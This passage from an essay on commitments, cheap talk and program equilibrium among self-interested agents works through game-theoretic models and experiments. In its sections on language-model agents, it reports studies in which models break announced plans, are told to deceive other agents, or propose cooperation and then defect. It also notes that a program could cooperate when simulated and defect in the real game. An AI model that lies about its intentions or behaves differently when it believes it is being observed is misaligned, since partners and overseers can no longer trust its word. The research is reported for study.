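| Stag hunt | Yes | No | Often, if the message comes before the choice |
| Prisoner's dilemma | No | No | No |

A stated intention works best when the parties have little need to bargain. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player wants the other to give up some payoff. When Charness tested this game, senders announced in 79% of cases that they would cooperate, but only about one in ten of those who announced it did so.

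### Steady plans and visible characters

Bratman's view of intentions as settled plans suggests an objection to the third premise. If B rarely reconsiders its plans, the chance that it will do the midnight check may be well above one third.

But such persistence is meant to save thinking, and B needs very little thought to see that it gains two points by skipping the check. Singh's rule, which ties an agent's effort to how much it values the goal, also gives B little reason to persist, since the check leaves B worse off. B might be stubborn by design, which would help A if A knew. But B would want A to think it stubborn whether or not it is, so its claim to be stubborn is also cheap talk.

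David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) raises the more ambitious objection that others can partly see what kind of agent they are dealing with. A *straightforward maximiser*, in his terms, does whatever benefits it most at the time. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, even if it could gain by cheating them, and defects against everyone else. Gauthier argues that agents do better as constrained maximisers if others can detect their disposition reliably enough.

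The condition can be worked out for the report-checking payoffs. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers among the agents one might meet. Let p be the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the probability that a straightforward maximiser successfully exploits a constrained one. In all other meetings, both agents defect and get 1. The expected payoffs are:

- Constrained maximiser: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q
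- Straightforward maximiser: 1 + 4rq

The constrained maximiser gains two points whenever it cooperates with another of its kind, and loses one whenever a straightforward maximiser exploits it. The straightforward maximiser gains four points from each successful exploitation. Constrained maximisers therefore do better if

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r)

If half the agents are constrained maximisers, p must be more than 2.5 times q. For example, if constrained maximisers recognise each other 80% of the time, cheats must succeed less than 32% of the time. If only one agent in ten is a constrained maximiser, p must be more than 6.5 times q. With the same 80% recognition rate, cheats must then succeed less than about 12% of the time.

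Gauthier's argument gives owners a reason to build agents that keep their word, provided that other agents can recognise them. It is less useful to an agent whose disposition is unknown and that wants to buy help tonight. Cheats also have a reason to copy whatever signs constrained maximisers show, which raises q. And if B's disposition holds at midnight against B's interest, B is no longer free to drop the plan when doing so would benefit it, so A is relying on something much firmer than the bare intention in the third premise.

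### People who keep promises nobody enforces

People often keep their word even when they could gain by breaking it. Farrell and Rabin mention evidence that, for moderate stakes, many people treat the prisoner's dilemma as a coordination game, in which they want to cooperate if the other person does. If so, monetary payoffs leave out part of what these people care about.

Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg used a two-player game to study promises in *Promises and Partnership* (2006). The first player could end the game, which gave both players $5, or trust the second player. A trusted second player could either take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave the first player $12 with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise. Without messages, 56% of first players trusted and 44% of second players chose to roll. When second players could first write a message,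 the figures rose to 74% and 67%. Charness and Dufwenberg attributed this to people feeling guilty about disappointing expectations they have raised.

Christoph Vanberg tested that explanation in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008). After pairs exchanged messages, he gave some decision-makers a new partner and let them see what someone else had promised that partner. The new partners didn't know about the switch, so their expectations were similar to those of partners who hadn't been switched. About three quarters of those who had made a promise kept it when they stayed with the same partner. Only a little over half were as generous to a new partner who had received a promise from someone else. People seem to care about keeping their own word, apart from any wish to avoid disappointing others.

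These results count against the view that only enforcement makes words valuable. But the participants typically promised something to a particular person, which is an unenforced commitment in the terms used here. Charness's earlier form only stated what the sender intended to play, and few senders kept to it in the prisoner's dilemma. The comparison is only suggestive, because the games differed in other ways and a handwritten message is more personal than a marked form. Vanberg's result points in the same direction, because expectations were similar with both partners and the main difference was who had made the promise.

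It is also unclear whether AI agents share this human tendency. An agent that cares only about its owner's payoff feels no guilt, and one trained on human writing may or may not have learned to act as if it felt guilty.

### What language-model agents do after announcing a plan

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play one-shot social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. The models defected throughout when they had no mechanism to support cooperation. They cooperated most when they could sign contracts about payments or hand their decisions to a mediator.

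In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models stick to announced actions. They told each model which action it had publicly announced and what the other players had announced, then asked for its actual choice. Across six one-shot games, the models chose a different action from the one they had announced in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4% for a small Qwen model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

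This is weak evidence about intentions, because the experimenters wrote the announcements, so the models were not departing from plans of their own. The instructions also told each model to maximise its payout. Some departures were harmless, such as backing out when two players had announced that they would volunteer for a job that needed only one. Models took opportunities to help themselves without hurting the group 72.9% of the time, and opportunities to gain at the group's expense 38.4% of the time. The second figure is closer to what a bargaining partner has to worry about. In most of the cases where they broke an announcement, most models showed little or no recognition in their written reasoning that they were doing so.

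The later experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let models write their own announcements. It put five agents in a group for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, saw the others' announcements and then chose an action. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others. The models tested were GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6.

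How often a model kept its announcements depended heavily on the game. In the Weakest Link game, each agent's effort reduces its own payoff, and its reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. An agent that plans to make no effort gets nothing from the others' work, so it has no reason to mislead them. Claude kept every announcement in this game when it played with copies of itself, and GPT broke 15.3% of its announcements.

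In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. Each gets a payoff of 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. If only one orders the expensive dish, that diner gets 6.8 and the others get 1.8. The game is a five-player prisoner's dilemma. GPT broke 96.7% of its announcements in it.

A high rate of broken announcements doesn't always mean betrayal. Llama broke 98.4% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, but it announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. Its groups averaged 2.99, close to the most they could all get.

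Honest announcements didn't guarantee a good result either. When Claude and GPT played the Diner's Dilemma together, both began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, but their payoffs stayed at 2, one point less than each would have earned if all had cooperated.

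An agent that trusted the others' announcements did worse. A single Llama agent that announced first in a group with four Claude agents averaged 0.02, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. When the Claude agents announced the cheap dish, Llama tended to order it, but they ordered the expensive one. The gap lasted from the first round through the tenth. Owners whose agents use different models can't assume that the other side treats "I will" as equally binding.

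*From Apology to Action* (2026) describes repeated games in which a Gemini agent announced cooperation for the next round, after which both agents cooperated, and a Claude agent proposed cooperation and then defected while its partner cooperated. Another Claude agent described mutual defection as cooperation, so an agent's words may not refer to the action a hearer would expect. These are selected exchanges and don't show how common each outcome is.

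### Reading the intention from the program

A might be able to read B's code, plan record or private notes, whereas it couldn't read a human partner's thoughts. This would address part of the fourth premise, because A would no longer depend on what B chose to say.

The private plans in Shi and colleagues' repeated games give some idea of how useful access to an agent's plan could be. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, the private plan had already described the departure more than 90% of the time, so a partner who could read it would usually have been warned. But when GPT-5.2 played the Volunteer's Dilemma, in which someone has to accept a loss or everyone suffers a larger one, the plans predicted only 4.5% of its broken announcements. In most of the other cases, the agent seems to have announced what it planned to do and changed the plan afterwards. A written plan is also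 text generated by the model, and may not reflect the computation that produces the action.

An agent may also stop running before it is time to carry out its plan. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines this problem by varying the resources available to language-model agents, such as memory that lasts between sessions, and testing whether the models can identify which ones they have. An agent may sincerely say it will check a report at midnight but have no process that will start it running then.

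Even if A reads B's plans perfectly, A learns only what B plans at the time. If A reads B's plan record at nine and helps at ten, B can delete the entry at eleven, or B's owner can replace the program. A can rely on B's code only if nobody can change it after A reads it and A can verify that it is the code that will run at midnight. The unchangeable program then serves as a commitment device. It could also read A's program and cooperate only if A's program will do the same, which is the idea behind program equilibrium in game theory.

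## Commitments that depend on the other side's commitment

Suppose a marketplace can enforce whatever agents A and B sign. A signs first and commits unconditionally to checking B's report. B still does best to defect, so B gets 5 and A gets 0.

Signing at the same moment doesn't help. If both agents commit unconditionally to cooperating, each gets 3, but either could have got 5 by leaving its form unsigned and defecting. A commitment to defect changes nothing, because the other agent expected defection anyway.

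A different form works better: "I will check the other agent's report if it has signed this same form, and otherwise I will not." The table shows the payoffs, with A's first. An agent that cooperates or defects "regardless" may have bound itself to that action beforehand or may choose it at the time.

| | B signs the form | B cooperates regardless | B defects regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A signs the form** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
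| **A cooperates regardless** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects regardless** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both sign, each gets 3. B has these ways to depart from that:

- If B cooperates regardless, A's form tells A to defect, and B gets 0.
- If B defects regardless, A defects too, and B gets 1.
- If B picks among its options at random, it gets an average of 3, 1 and 0, which is below 3 unless it always signs.

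The same holds for A, so mutual cooperation is now a Nash equilibrium. Whatever B does, A gets at least as much by signing as by doing anything else, so A can safely sign first without predicting what B will do. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because if one agent never signs, the other gets 1 whether or not it signs.

*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) illustrates conditional commitments with a divorce. Each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, hire a tough one, or go without. A flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, and a tough lawyer never cooperates. If the fees are negligible, both spouses do best to hire a flexible lawyer.

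### What unconditional commitments can do

Unconditional commitments are useful in games where the other side wants to respond in kind. In the stag hunt, if Artemis binds herself to hunt stag and Calliope can see this, Calliope's best response is to join her. Aumann's doubt about announced plans no longer applies, because Artemis can no longer switch to hunting rabbits.

A player can also commit to a range of actions instead of a single one. A firm can cap its capacity, and a candidate can promise not to raise taxes by more than a certain percentage. Ludovic Renou studied such commitments in *Commitment Games* (2009). According to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, a player can lead the others to cooperate by ruling out some of its own threats, but no commitment of this kind produces mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

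In *Bilateral Commitment*, Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006) work out what two players can achieve if they simultaneously commit to ranges of actions and then each choose an action within their own range. They show that at least one player must play a best reply to the other's final action. If neither did, each would be at the edge of its range, and either could have gained by choosing a slightly different range that let it move towards its best reply while the other stayed where it was.

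In one example, two sellers each choose a price between $0 and $6. A seller that charges p while the other charges q sells 12 − 2p + q units and has no costs. The seller's best reply to q is to charge (12 + q)/4.

| Situation | Prices | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| No commitments | $4.00 and $4.00 | $32.00 and $32.00 |
| The first seller commits to $4.29 | $4.29 and $4.07 | $32.14 and $33.15 |
| Both charge the price that is best for them jointly | $6.00 and $6.00 | $36.00 and $36.00 |

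The first seller's commitment helps both sellers, but only slightly. Unconditional commitments can't get them both to $6, because if one charged $6, the other would rather charge $4.50 and earn $40.50. Bade and colleagues find that the outcomes players can reach with unconditional commitments are almost always inefficient, and that extra rounds of commitment don't make more outcomes reachable. Their proof requires actions on a continuous scale, so it doesn't cover the report-checking table. But unconditional commitments fail there for a similar reason, because neither agent is making a best reply when both cooperate.

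A promise to match any competitor's price is conditional and much more powerful. A rival that cuts its price wins no customers, because the first seller's price falls with it. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which such promises make the monopoly price every seller's best choice whatever the others do. The sellers gain at their customers' expense, so a Pareto improvement for the parties to a commitment can still harm others.

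### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues prove a general result for two-player games with finitely many actions and payoffs that both players know. It uses two ideas. A player's *minmax payoff* is the most it can get when the other player tries to minimize its payoff. In the report-checking game it is 1, because A can get at most 1 if B defects. A *correlated strategy* is a lottery over the cells of the payoff table, such as tossing a coin to decide which agent does the checking.

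Their theorem states that any such game has a set of voluntary commitment devices that can support every correlated strategy giving each player at least its minmax payoff on average. Each of these strategies is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium in the choice of devices. The name *folk theorem* comes from older results about repeated games, where patient players can support the same range of payoffs by threatening to punish each other later. Here the players meet only once, and the threat of punishment comes from the devices.

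In the report-checking game, the theorem covers both mutual cooperation and a coin toss between mutual cooperation and the outcome where only B helps. The coin toss gives A an average of 4 and B an average of 1.5. The most lopsided deal the theorem supports gives A about 4.33 and B exactly 1. The theorem therefore does not determine which of the many possible deals the agents will reach.

The proof builds the devices explicitly. Each player submits a lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both name the same lottery, the device adds the two numbers, drops any whole part and uses the remainder to draw the outcome from that lottery. If the lotteries differ, or one player leaves the lottery blank, each player takes their fallback action.

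Suppose the agents name a lottery in which both help if the remainder is below 0.5, and only B helps otherwise. If A submits 0.7 and B submits 0.6, the sum is 1.3, the remainder is 0.3, and both must help. Neither agent can bias the result, because as long as the other picks its number at random, the remainder is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Nor does either agent gain by naming a different lottery, because the other then falls back on the action that holds the deviating agent to its minmax payoff.

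Players must also remain free not to commit. If a designer could force agents to use a device, it could offer only one that always cooperates, and we would learn nothing about what self-interested agents would choose. Kalai and colleagues therefore let each player take any ordinary action without using a device. The other player's device may respond to a player's decision not to commit, but not to the action that player then takes. Otherwise the device could choose the most harmful reply to that action. Under this rule, a player that doesn't commit can always secure its minmax payoff, so no equilibrium gives it less.

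Whoever builds the devices needs to know only the available actions, not the players' payoffs, so a marketplace could offer them without asking owners what they want. The players must coordinate closely, because they fall back to their minmax payoffs unless they name exactly the same lottery. Kalai and colleagues leave open how the result extends to larger groups, where one has to decide whose devices can observe whose and whether the other players can secretly coordinate a punishment.

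### When each commitment refers to the other

The form in the report-checking example depends only on whether the other agent has signed the same form. A more natural wording would be "I will do whatever you do". If both agents sign that, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the commitments, and nothing determines which will happen. If A promises to match B and B promises to do the opposite of A, no pair of actions satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two shops that each advertise a television for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, which is impossible because each price would have to be $50 below the other.

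These cases differ from a deadlock, in which a merchant ships only after payment and a customer pays only after delivery. In a deadlock, the two commitments are consistent, but neither takes effect.

The game theorist Nigel Howard tried to avoid this circularity in 1971 with an infinite hierarchy of rules. Players choose actions at the lowest level, rules for responding to actions at the next level, rules for responding to those rules above that, and so on. In Kalai and colleagues' simpler solution, a commitment may refer to the other side's commitment but not to its final action, and it must specify a definite response to every commitment the other side could make. For example, a newspaper could require each advertisement to contain a posted price and a rule for responding to the competitor's *posted* price. If both shops post $500 and promise to go $50 below the other's posted price, both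 sell at $450.

### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz turned this idea into something a computer can carry out. Each player submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program as input and returns an action. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is identical to it, character for character, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player that submits anything else against it gets at most 1, because it will defect. The program only compares text and never has to predict what the other will do, so it avoids circular reasoning.

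Cooperation isn't guaranteed, because players can also submit programs that ignore their input. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that such programs reproduce every equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomizes. Two programs that always defect are therefore also a program equilibrium.

Tennenholtz's result also covers fewer outcomes than the commitment folk theorem. Kalai and colleagues compare the two in a game where two firms decide whether to enter a market. If only one enters, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both enter, each gets 1, and if neither does, each gets 0. When the firms use a shared coin toss to decide which one enters, each gets 5 on average. Tennenholtz's programs randomise separately, so sometimes both firms enter or both stay out, and the highest equal payoff is about 2.78 each on average.

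Comparing texts is also brittle. An extra space or a renamed variable is enough to make two programs with the same behaviour defect against each other, and programmers at two companies are unlikely to write identical text by chance. Researchers have tried to replace the comparison with a test of what the other program will do.

#### Cooperation by proof

FairBot, a program that Barasz and colleagues introduced in 2014, uses one such test. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*).

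Two FairBots might seem to wait for each other, since each needs a proof about a program that needs a proof about it. A result called Löb's theorem breaks the circle. Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate", and let □P mean that P has a proof. The argument runs as follows:

1. If P has a proof, each FairBot finds it and cooperates, so P is true.
2. Step 1 follows from the programs' text, so it has a proof itself: □(□P → P).
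3. By Löb's theorem, □(□P → P) implies □P.
4. P therefore has a proof, both FairBots find it, and both cooperate.

To exploit FairBot, a program would have to defect even though FairBot had proved that it would cooperate. That can't happen if the proof system proves only true statements. Every program therefore either cooperates with FairBot and gets at most 3, or defects and gets 1, so two FairBots form a program equilibrium, even if their source code differs. FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which gets it 3 when defecting would have got it 5.

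The argument assumes that FairBot can search for as long as it needs. In practice it has to stop at some point, and no method can work out the behaviour of every possible program. FairBot will therefore sometimes defect against a program that would have cooperated.

#### Cooperation by simulation

Running the other program is easier than proving things about it, but two programs that begin by simulating each other will never finish. In *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld solves this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability e. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its action. Every simulation has some chance of stopping, so the chain eventually ends, after about 20 runs on average if e is 0.05.

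When two such programs meet, the last one in the chain cooperates and each of the others copies it, so both players cooperate. To see whether B could gain by submitting something else, let q be the probability that B's program cooperates with A's. A's program then cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)q. On the report-checking payoffs, B expects

1 + 4e + (3 − 5e)q − (1 − e)q²

If e is at most one third, B's average payoff is highest at q = 1, where B gets 3. With e = 0.05, a program that always defects gets only 1.2. Cooperating outright lowers A's average against such a program from 1 to 0.95. The calculation assumes that B's program can't tell a simulation from the real game. A program that could tell them apart would cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real game.

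Programs that analyse unfamiliar code have had mixed success in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code. Analysing the code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. The organisers of a successor tournament gave entrants a protected way to simulate their opponents.

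### When the agents know different things

So far, both agents have known all the payoffs. When they don't, their commitments can also carry information. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a prize is in one of three places. One player stands at the first place and one at the second, and each knows only whether the prize is where it stands. Each then picks a place, and each wins $1 if both pick the right one. Without communication, they can expect at most two thirds of a dollar each.

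Each player now chooses between a stubborn device, which stays put, and a flexible one. The flexible device goes to the other player's place if the other's device is stubborn, and to the third place if both are flexible. A player that has found the prize chooses the stubborn device, and a player that hasn't chooses the flexible one, so they always meet at the prize.

Both players in that game want the same thing, but agents with opposed interests may prefer to hide what they know. B might agree to a fair deal if it knew how much A's help costs A, but A may fear that B would use the figure to drive a harder bargain. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton address this problem in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) with devices that can also make disclosure conditional, so that A reveals its cost only if B's device is bound to use the figure in an agreed way. They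 prove a folk theorem for games with private information that gives conditions under which agents can reach deals that are efficient given the true facts. They also show how programs that read each other could implement such devices, at least approximately.

The devices in the model disclose the truth, but an agent whose costs are known only to its owner and not written down would have no obvious way to prove them. The approach also requires agents to show each other their source code, which *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* describes as impractical in many settings.

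### Propose, accept, act

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* avoids both the circularity and the need to read code by giving agents something much smaller to commit to. In its *Markov commitment game*, every step has three stages:

1. Each agent proposes an action for itself.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and accepts or refuses the joint plan.
3. If everyone has accepted, all of them must carry out the plan. If anyone has refused, each agent acts as it likes.

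Acceptance is a conditional commitment, because it binds an agent only if all the others accept too. The agents accept a concrete list of actions, so none of them has to interpret a rule about another agent's rule. The game's environment enforces the plan.

The paper proves that mutual cooperation is a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium of this game when the underlying game is a prisoner's dilemma. Its payoffs differ from those in the report-checking table, but they have the same order, so the proof carries over. Let both agents propose to cooperate, accept any plan in which the other cooperates, refuse to cooperate with a defector, and defect if there is no agreement. Each gets 3. A can depart from this in the following ways:

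- If A proposes to defect, B refuses. A then gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.
- If A proposes to cooperate but refuses the plan, there is again no agreement, and A gets at most 1.
- If A changes only what it would do without an agreement, or how it would answer proposals that nobody makes, it still gets 3.

Mutual defection is also an equilibrium here, because when both agents refuse everything, neither can gain by changing alone. Agents that learn by trial and error may therefore settle into mutual defection before they discover that agreements benefit them.

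#### How the learning rule gives credit for acceptance

The paper's method, *differentiable commitment learning*, trains three policies for each agent: what to propose, when to accept, and what to do without an agreement. Its learning rule includes the effect of a proposal on whether the other agents accept it. An ordinary reinforcement learner treats the other agents as part of its environment. It can learn that some proposals are followed by higher rewards, but its learning rule doesn't include the reason.

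The idea is easiest to see in a single step. Let M be A's payoff from the joint plan, F its payoff without an agreement, and P the probability that everyone accepts. A's expected payoff is

V = P·M + (1 − P)·F

If A makes a small change to a number η that shapes its proposals, its expected payoff changes at the rate

dV/dη = P·dM/dη + (M − F)·dP/dη

The first term is the direct effect of a better or worse plan. The second is the benefit to A of making the plan more acceptable, which is proportional to what A gains from an agreement. In the report-checking game, that gain, M − F, is 3 − 1 = 2 for a plan of mutual cooperation. A proposal that raises the chance of acceptance by ten percentage points is then worth 0.2 to A, even if it does nothing else for A.

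To calculate dP/dη, A has to know how the others' acceptance depends on its proposal. In the centralised version of the method, each agent has access to the others' policies during training. In the decentralised version, each agent estimates those policies from the others' behaviour.

An optional penalty applies to proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be with no agreement. This helps the agents find good plans early. Because the penalty counts other agents' losses, agents trained with it are not purely selfish when they make proposals, though they remain selfish when they decide whether to accept.

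#### Results

In the prisoner's dilemma, both versions learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation almost every time, and to defect whenever there was no agreement. The payoffs were −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection, so the two agents' total was −2. Ordinary independent learners ended in mutual defection, for a total of −4. Learners that could sign contracts to pay each other failed to find a contract both would accept, and also ended in mutual defection. Learners with a mediator that tried to maximise the total came second. When the mediator also had to respect the agents' own incentives, training settled on neither cooperation nor defection.

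In the next test, which lasted 16 steps, two agents started at opposite ends of a row of four squares. For each square an agent had advanced towards the other's end, it gained 1 per step and the other lost 2. If both stayed where they started, each got 0 per step, and if both advanced all the way, each got −3. Only agents using the new method learned to stay close to the cooperative total of 0.

A third game shows why the length of a commitment matters. In each round, one agent could give up 1 so that the other gained 2. No plan for a single round benefits both, so agents that commit one round at a time have nothing to agree on. When the learners could commit to several rounds at once, they took turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 per round instead of 0.

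Larger groups were harder in a public goods game, where each agent could contribute to a pool that grew by half before the agents shared it. The table gives the results for the version with the optional penalty. The last column assumes equal shares and contributions of at most 1, so n agents could earn at most n/2 in total.

| Agents | Plans that everyone accepted | Total payoff | Share of the possible total | Training time |
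|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 0.997 | 100% | 4 hours |
| 3 | 99.4% | 1.491 | 99% | 7 hours |
| 5 | 99.6% | 1.989 | 80% | 12 hours |
| 10 | 99.1% | 3.659 | 73% | 32 hours |

The ten agents accepted nearly every plan, but the plans left more than a quarter of the possible gain unused. Agents can therefore agree often and still reach mediocre agreements. The paper gives no results for competing methods in this game, so it is hard to tell whether they would have done worse.

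Enforcement is built into all these experiments, so an agent can't depart from a plan it has accepted. With enforcement in place, the learners protect themselves reasonably well. If a learner meets an agent that always proposes to defect, it refuses and defects too.

### Language models that read each other's programs

Program equilibrium was purely theoretical for a long time, partly because learned policies are hard to read. Lin and colleagues point out that a neural network can have millions of parameters, and that networks with very different parameters can behave the same way. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) mentions an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learners could see each other's policies and still didn't settle on cooperation. Program equilibrium may now be practical because language models can read and write ordinary code.

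Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models understand such code. They took 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. Its accuracy was 84% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with meaningless strings, so it was not relying only on the names. A weaker model, Mistral Small, got 40% when it had to answer at once and 80% when it could reason first. Programs that used randomness were harder for the models to judge.

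These are good scores, but the task is easier than the one a bargaining agent faces. The partner in the test was fixed and simple, whereas B's program might react to the details of A's. No one had written the programs to mislead a reader, either.

The second experiment let agents write programs for each other to read. Each agent, built on the model Kimi K2, submitted a program that played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the report-checking table. Then, in each of ten rounds of rewriting, it saw the other agent's code and could change its own. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried most often to exploit their opponents, and only they used feints, but they didn't do substantially better than the agents they played against. The honest agents relied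 heavily on countermeasures and used direct imitation the most.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to reading code. The programs played ten rounds against each other, so they could also reward cooperation and punish defection in later rounds. The agents could rewrite their programs after every ten rounds, so each program committed its agent for only ten rounds at a time.

Lin and colleagues used a language model differently, to update the agents' programs in turn. While one agent's program stayed fixed, o4-mini wrote the best reply to it, then tested and revised that reply. In three small coordination games, the agents reached the best joint outcome almost immediately. In a harder task, where two agents had to collect food together on a grid, performance varied widely and fell in the later stages.

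The agents in these tasks shared their rewards, so neither could gain by cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same procedure could easily end in defection. If A's program always cooperates, the best reply is a program that defects, and the better a model reads A's code, the sooner it will find that reply. Readable code supports cooperation in this game only if what A's program does also depends on B's program.

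## Trading one obligation for another

Agents that can't read each other's programs have to build up their commitments by exchanging messages. Suppose A writes to B, "I will check your report tonight if you commit to checking mine." On Singh's account, this offer already creates a conditional commitment with A as debtor, while B owes nothing yet. B replies with a counter-offer, "I will check the tables in yours if you commit to checking all of mine." This creates a second conditional commitment, with B as debtor. A's offer stays open until A withdraws it or it expires, unless the marketplace treats a counter-offer as a refusal. If A now answers, "I commit to checking all of yours", A is unconditionally committed to doing so. This also meets the condition of B's offer, so B is then unconditionally committed to checking the tables in A's report.

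The trade works because each agent asks only for a commitment in return. If A had written "if you check mine", it would owe nothing until B had finished checking. That is safer for A, but B can insist on the same condition, and then neither agent starts.

### When both sides wait

Yolum and Singh (2007), in *Enacting Protocols by Commitment Concession*, study this deadlock in a purchase. A merchant commits to shipping goods if the customer pays, and the customer commits to paying if the merchant ships. The price is $10. The goods are worth $11 to the customer, and parting with them costs the merchant $9. The table shows each side's gain or loss in dollars.

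| | Customer | Merchant |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0 | 0 |
| Merchant ships, customer doesn't pay | +11 | −9 |
| Customer pays, merchant doesn't ship | −10 | +10 |
| Both do their part | +1 | +1 |

Each side gains $1 from the trade, but whoever goes first risks losing far more. A merchant that ships first gains $1 if the customer pays and loses $9 if the customer doesn't, so shipping first is worthwhile only if the chance of payment is above 90%. Paying first is worthwhile for the customer only if the chance of delivery is above 10/11, or about 91%.

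The customer can word its commitment in three ways. Yolum and Singh compare them by looking one step ahead, at what the customer will have to do if the merchant responds and what the customer will have by then.

| The customer commits to paying... | Risk to the customer | Benefit to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| if the merchant delivers | It owes the payment | It has the goods |
| if the merchant commits to delivering | It owes the payment | The merchant owes it the goods |
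| whatever the merchant does | It has to pay | None |

The top row is best for the customer, because the customer owes nothing if the goods never arrive. Under the middle row, the customer may have to pay a merchant that then fails to deliver. The less the customer trusts the merchant, the worse this is, since a commitment from a perfectly reliable merchant would be worth as much as the goods. If the customer commits unconditionally, it can only hope that the merchant will commit too.

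In a two-party trade, each party's risk is the other's benefit. The merchant therefore ranks these wordings in the opposite order from the customer. Its own safest wording is to ship only after payment.

### Conceding a little at a time

Yolum and Singh break the deadlock by adapting an older negotiation method called monotonic concession, in which each side keeps revising its offer towards something the other can accept. Here the agents concede by strengthening their commitments. They take turns, and each can choose from six moves.

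| Move | When an agent can make it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Create | It wants something from the other agent | The customer commits to paying if the merchant delivers |
| Challenge | It has received such an offer but doesn't trust the other agent | The merchant commits to delivering if the customer pays first |
| Accept | It has received such an offer and trusts the other agent enough | The merchant commits to delivering, with no condition |
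| Complement | Each agent is waiting for the other to act | One of them drops its condition |
| Ponens | The other agent has committed outright to what it asked for | The customer commits to paying, with no condition |
| Discharge | Each agent owes the other something outright | The merchant delivers |

Yolum and Singh use simpler numbers to show how the value of the purchase changes as it proceeds. Each side values what it wants at 2 and what it has to give up at −1. An unconditional commitment counts for half as much as the act itself, and a conditional commitment counts for a quarter as much.

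| Latest step | Customer | Merchant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer offers to pay on delivery | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Merchant commits to delivering | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Customer commits to paying | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Merchant delivers | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Customer pays | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Each step makes the agent that takes it slightly worse off, by at most 0.5, and the other agent better off. By contrast, a merchant that delivered without any commitment from the customer would drop from 0 to −1 in one step. If one agent stops conceding, the other can stop too, having lost little.

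Yolum and Singh's theorem states that the agents will reach a state in which both have what they wanted if every agent makes one of these moves at every turn. This condition is demanding because the rules permit the moves but don't require them. An agent will concede only if the step carries no more risk than it tolerates, and two agents that don't trust each other can both challenge and end up back where they started. The model also leaves out message delays.

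The proof relies on every step raising the total. This holds for the numbers in the table but not for every case the theorem is meant to cover. In the dollar example, the payment costs the customer exactly the $10 the merchant receives. Together, the customer's steps from first offer to payment therefore leave the total unchanged, so they can't all raise it. The definitions also allow a distrustful merchant to put no value on the customer's commitment, in which case making the commitment leaves the customer worse off without benefiting the merchant.

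The last step is the weakest because, once the goods have arrived, paying takes the customer from 1.50 to 1.00. Yolum and Singh's discharge rule no longer applies at that point, since it requires each side to owe the other something and the merchant owes nothing. Small concessions help agents discover whether the other side is willing to trade, but the merchant still has to hand over all of the goods before it gets the money, so it needs an honest customer or some way of enforcing the debt.

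### Circles of three or more

A deadlock can involve more than two agents. Suppose A will check B's report once C has checked A's, B will check C's once A has checked B's, and C will check A's once B has checked C's. Wan and Singh (2005), in *Formalizing and Achieving Multiparty Agreements via Commitments*, prove that nobody in such a circle will ever act unless someone changes a commitment. They offer these ways out:

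- **All or none.** A coordinator asks every agent whether it would drop its condition. If all say yes, all the commitments become unconditional. If anyone says no, they stay as they were.
- **Unconditional yield.** One agent drops its condition because it trusts the others to follow. If A does this, it checks B's report, B then checks C's, and C checks A's.
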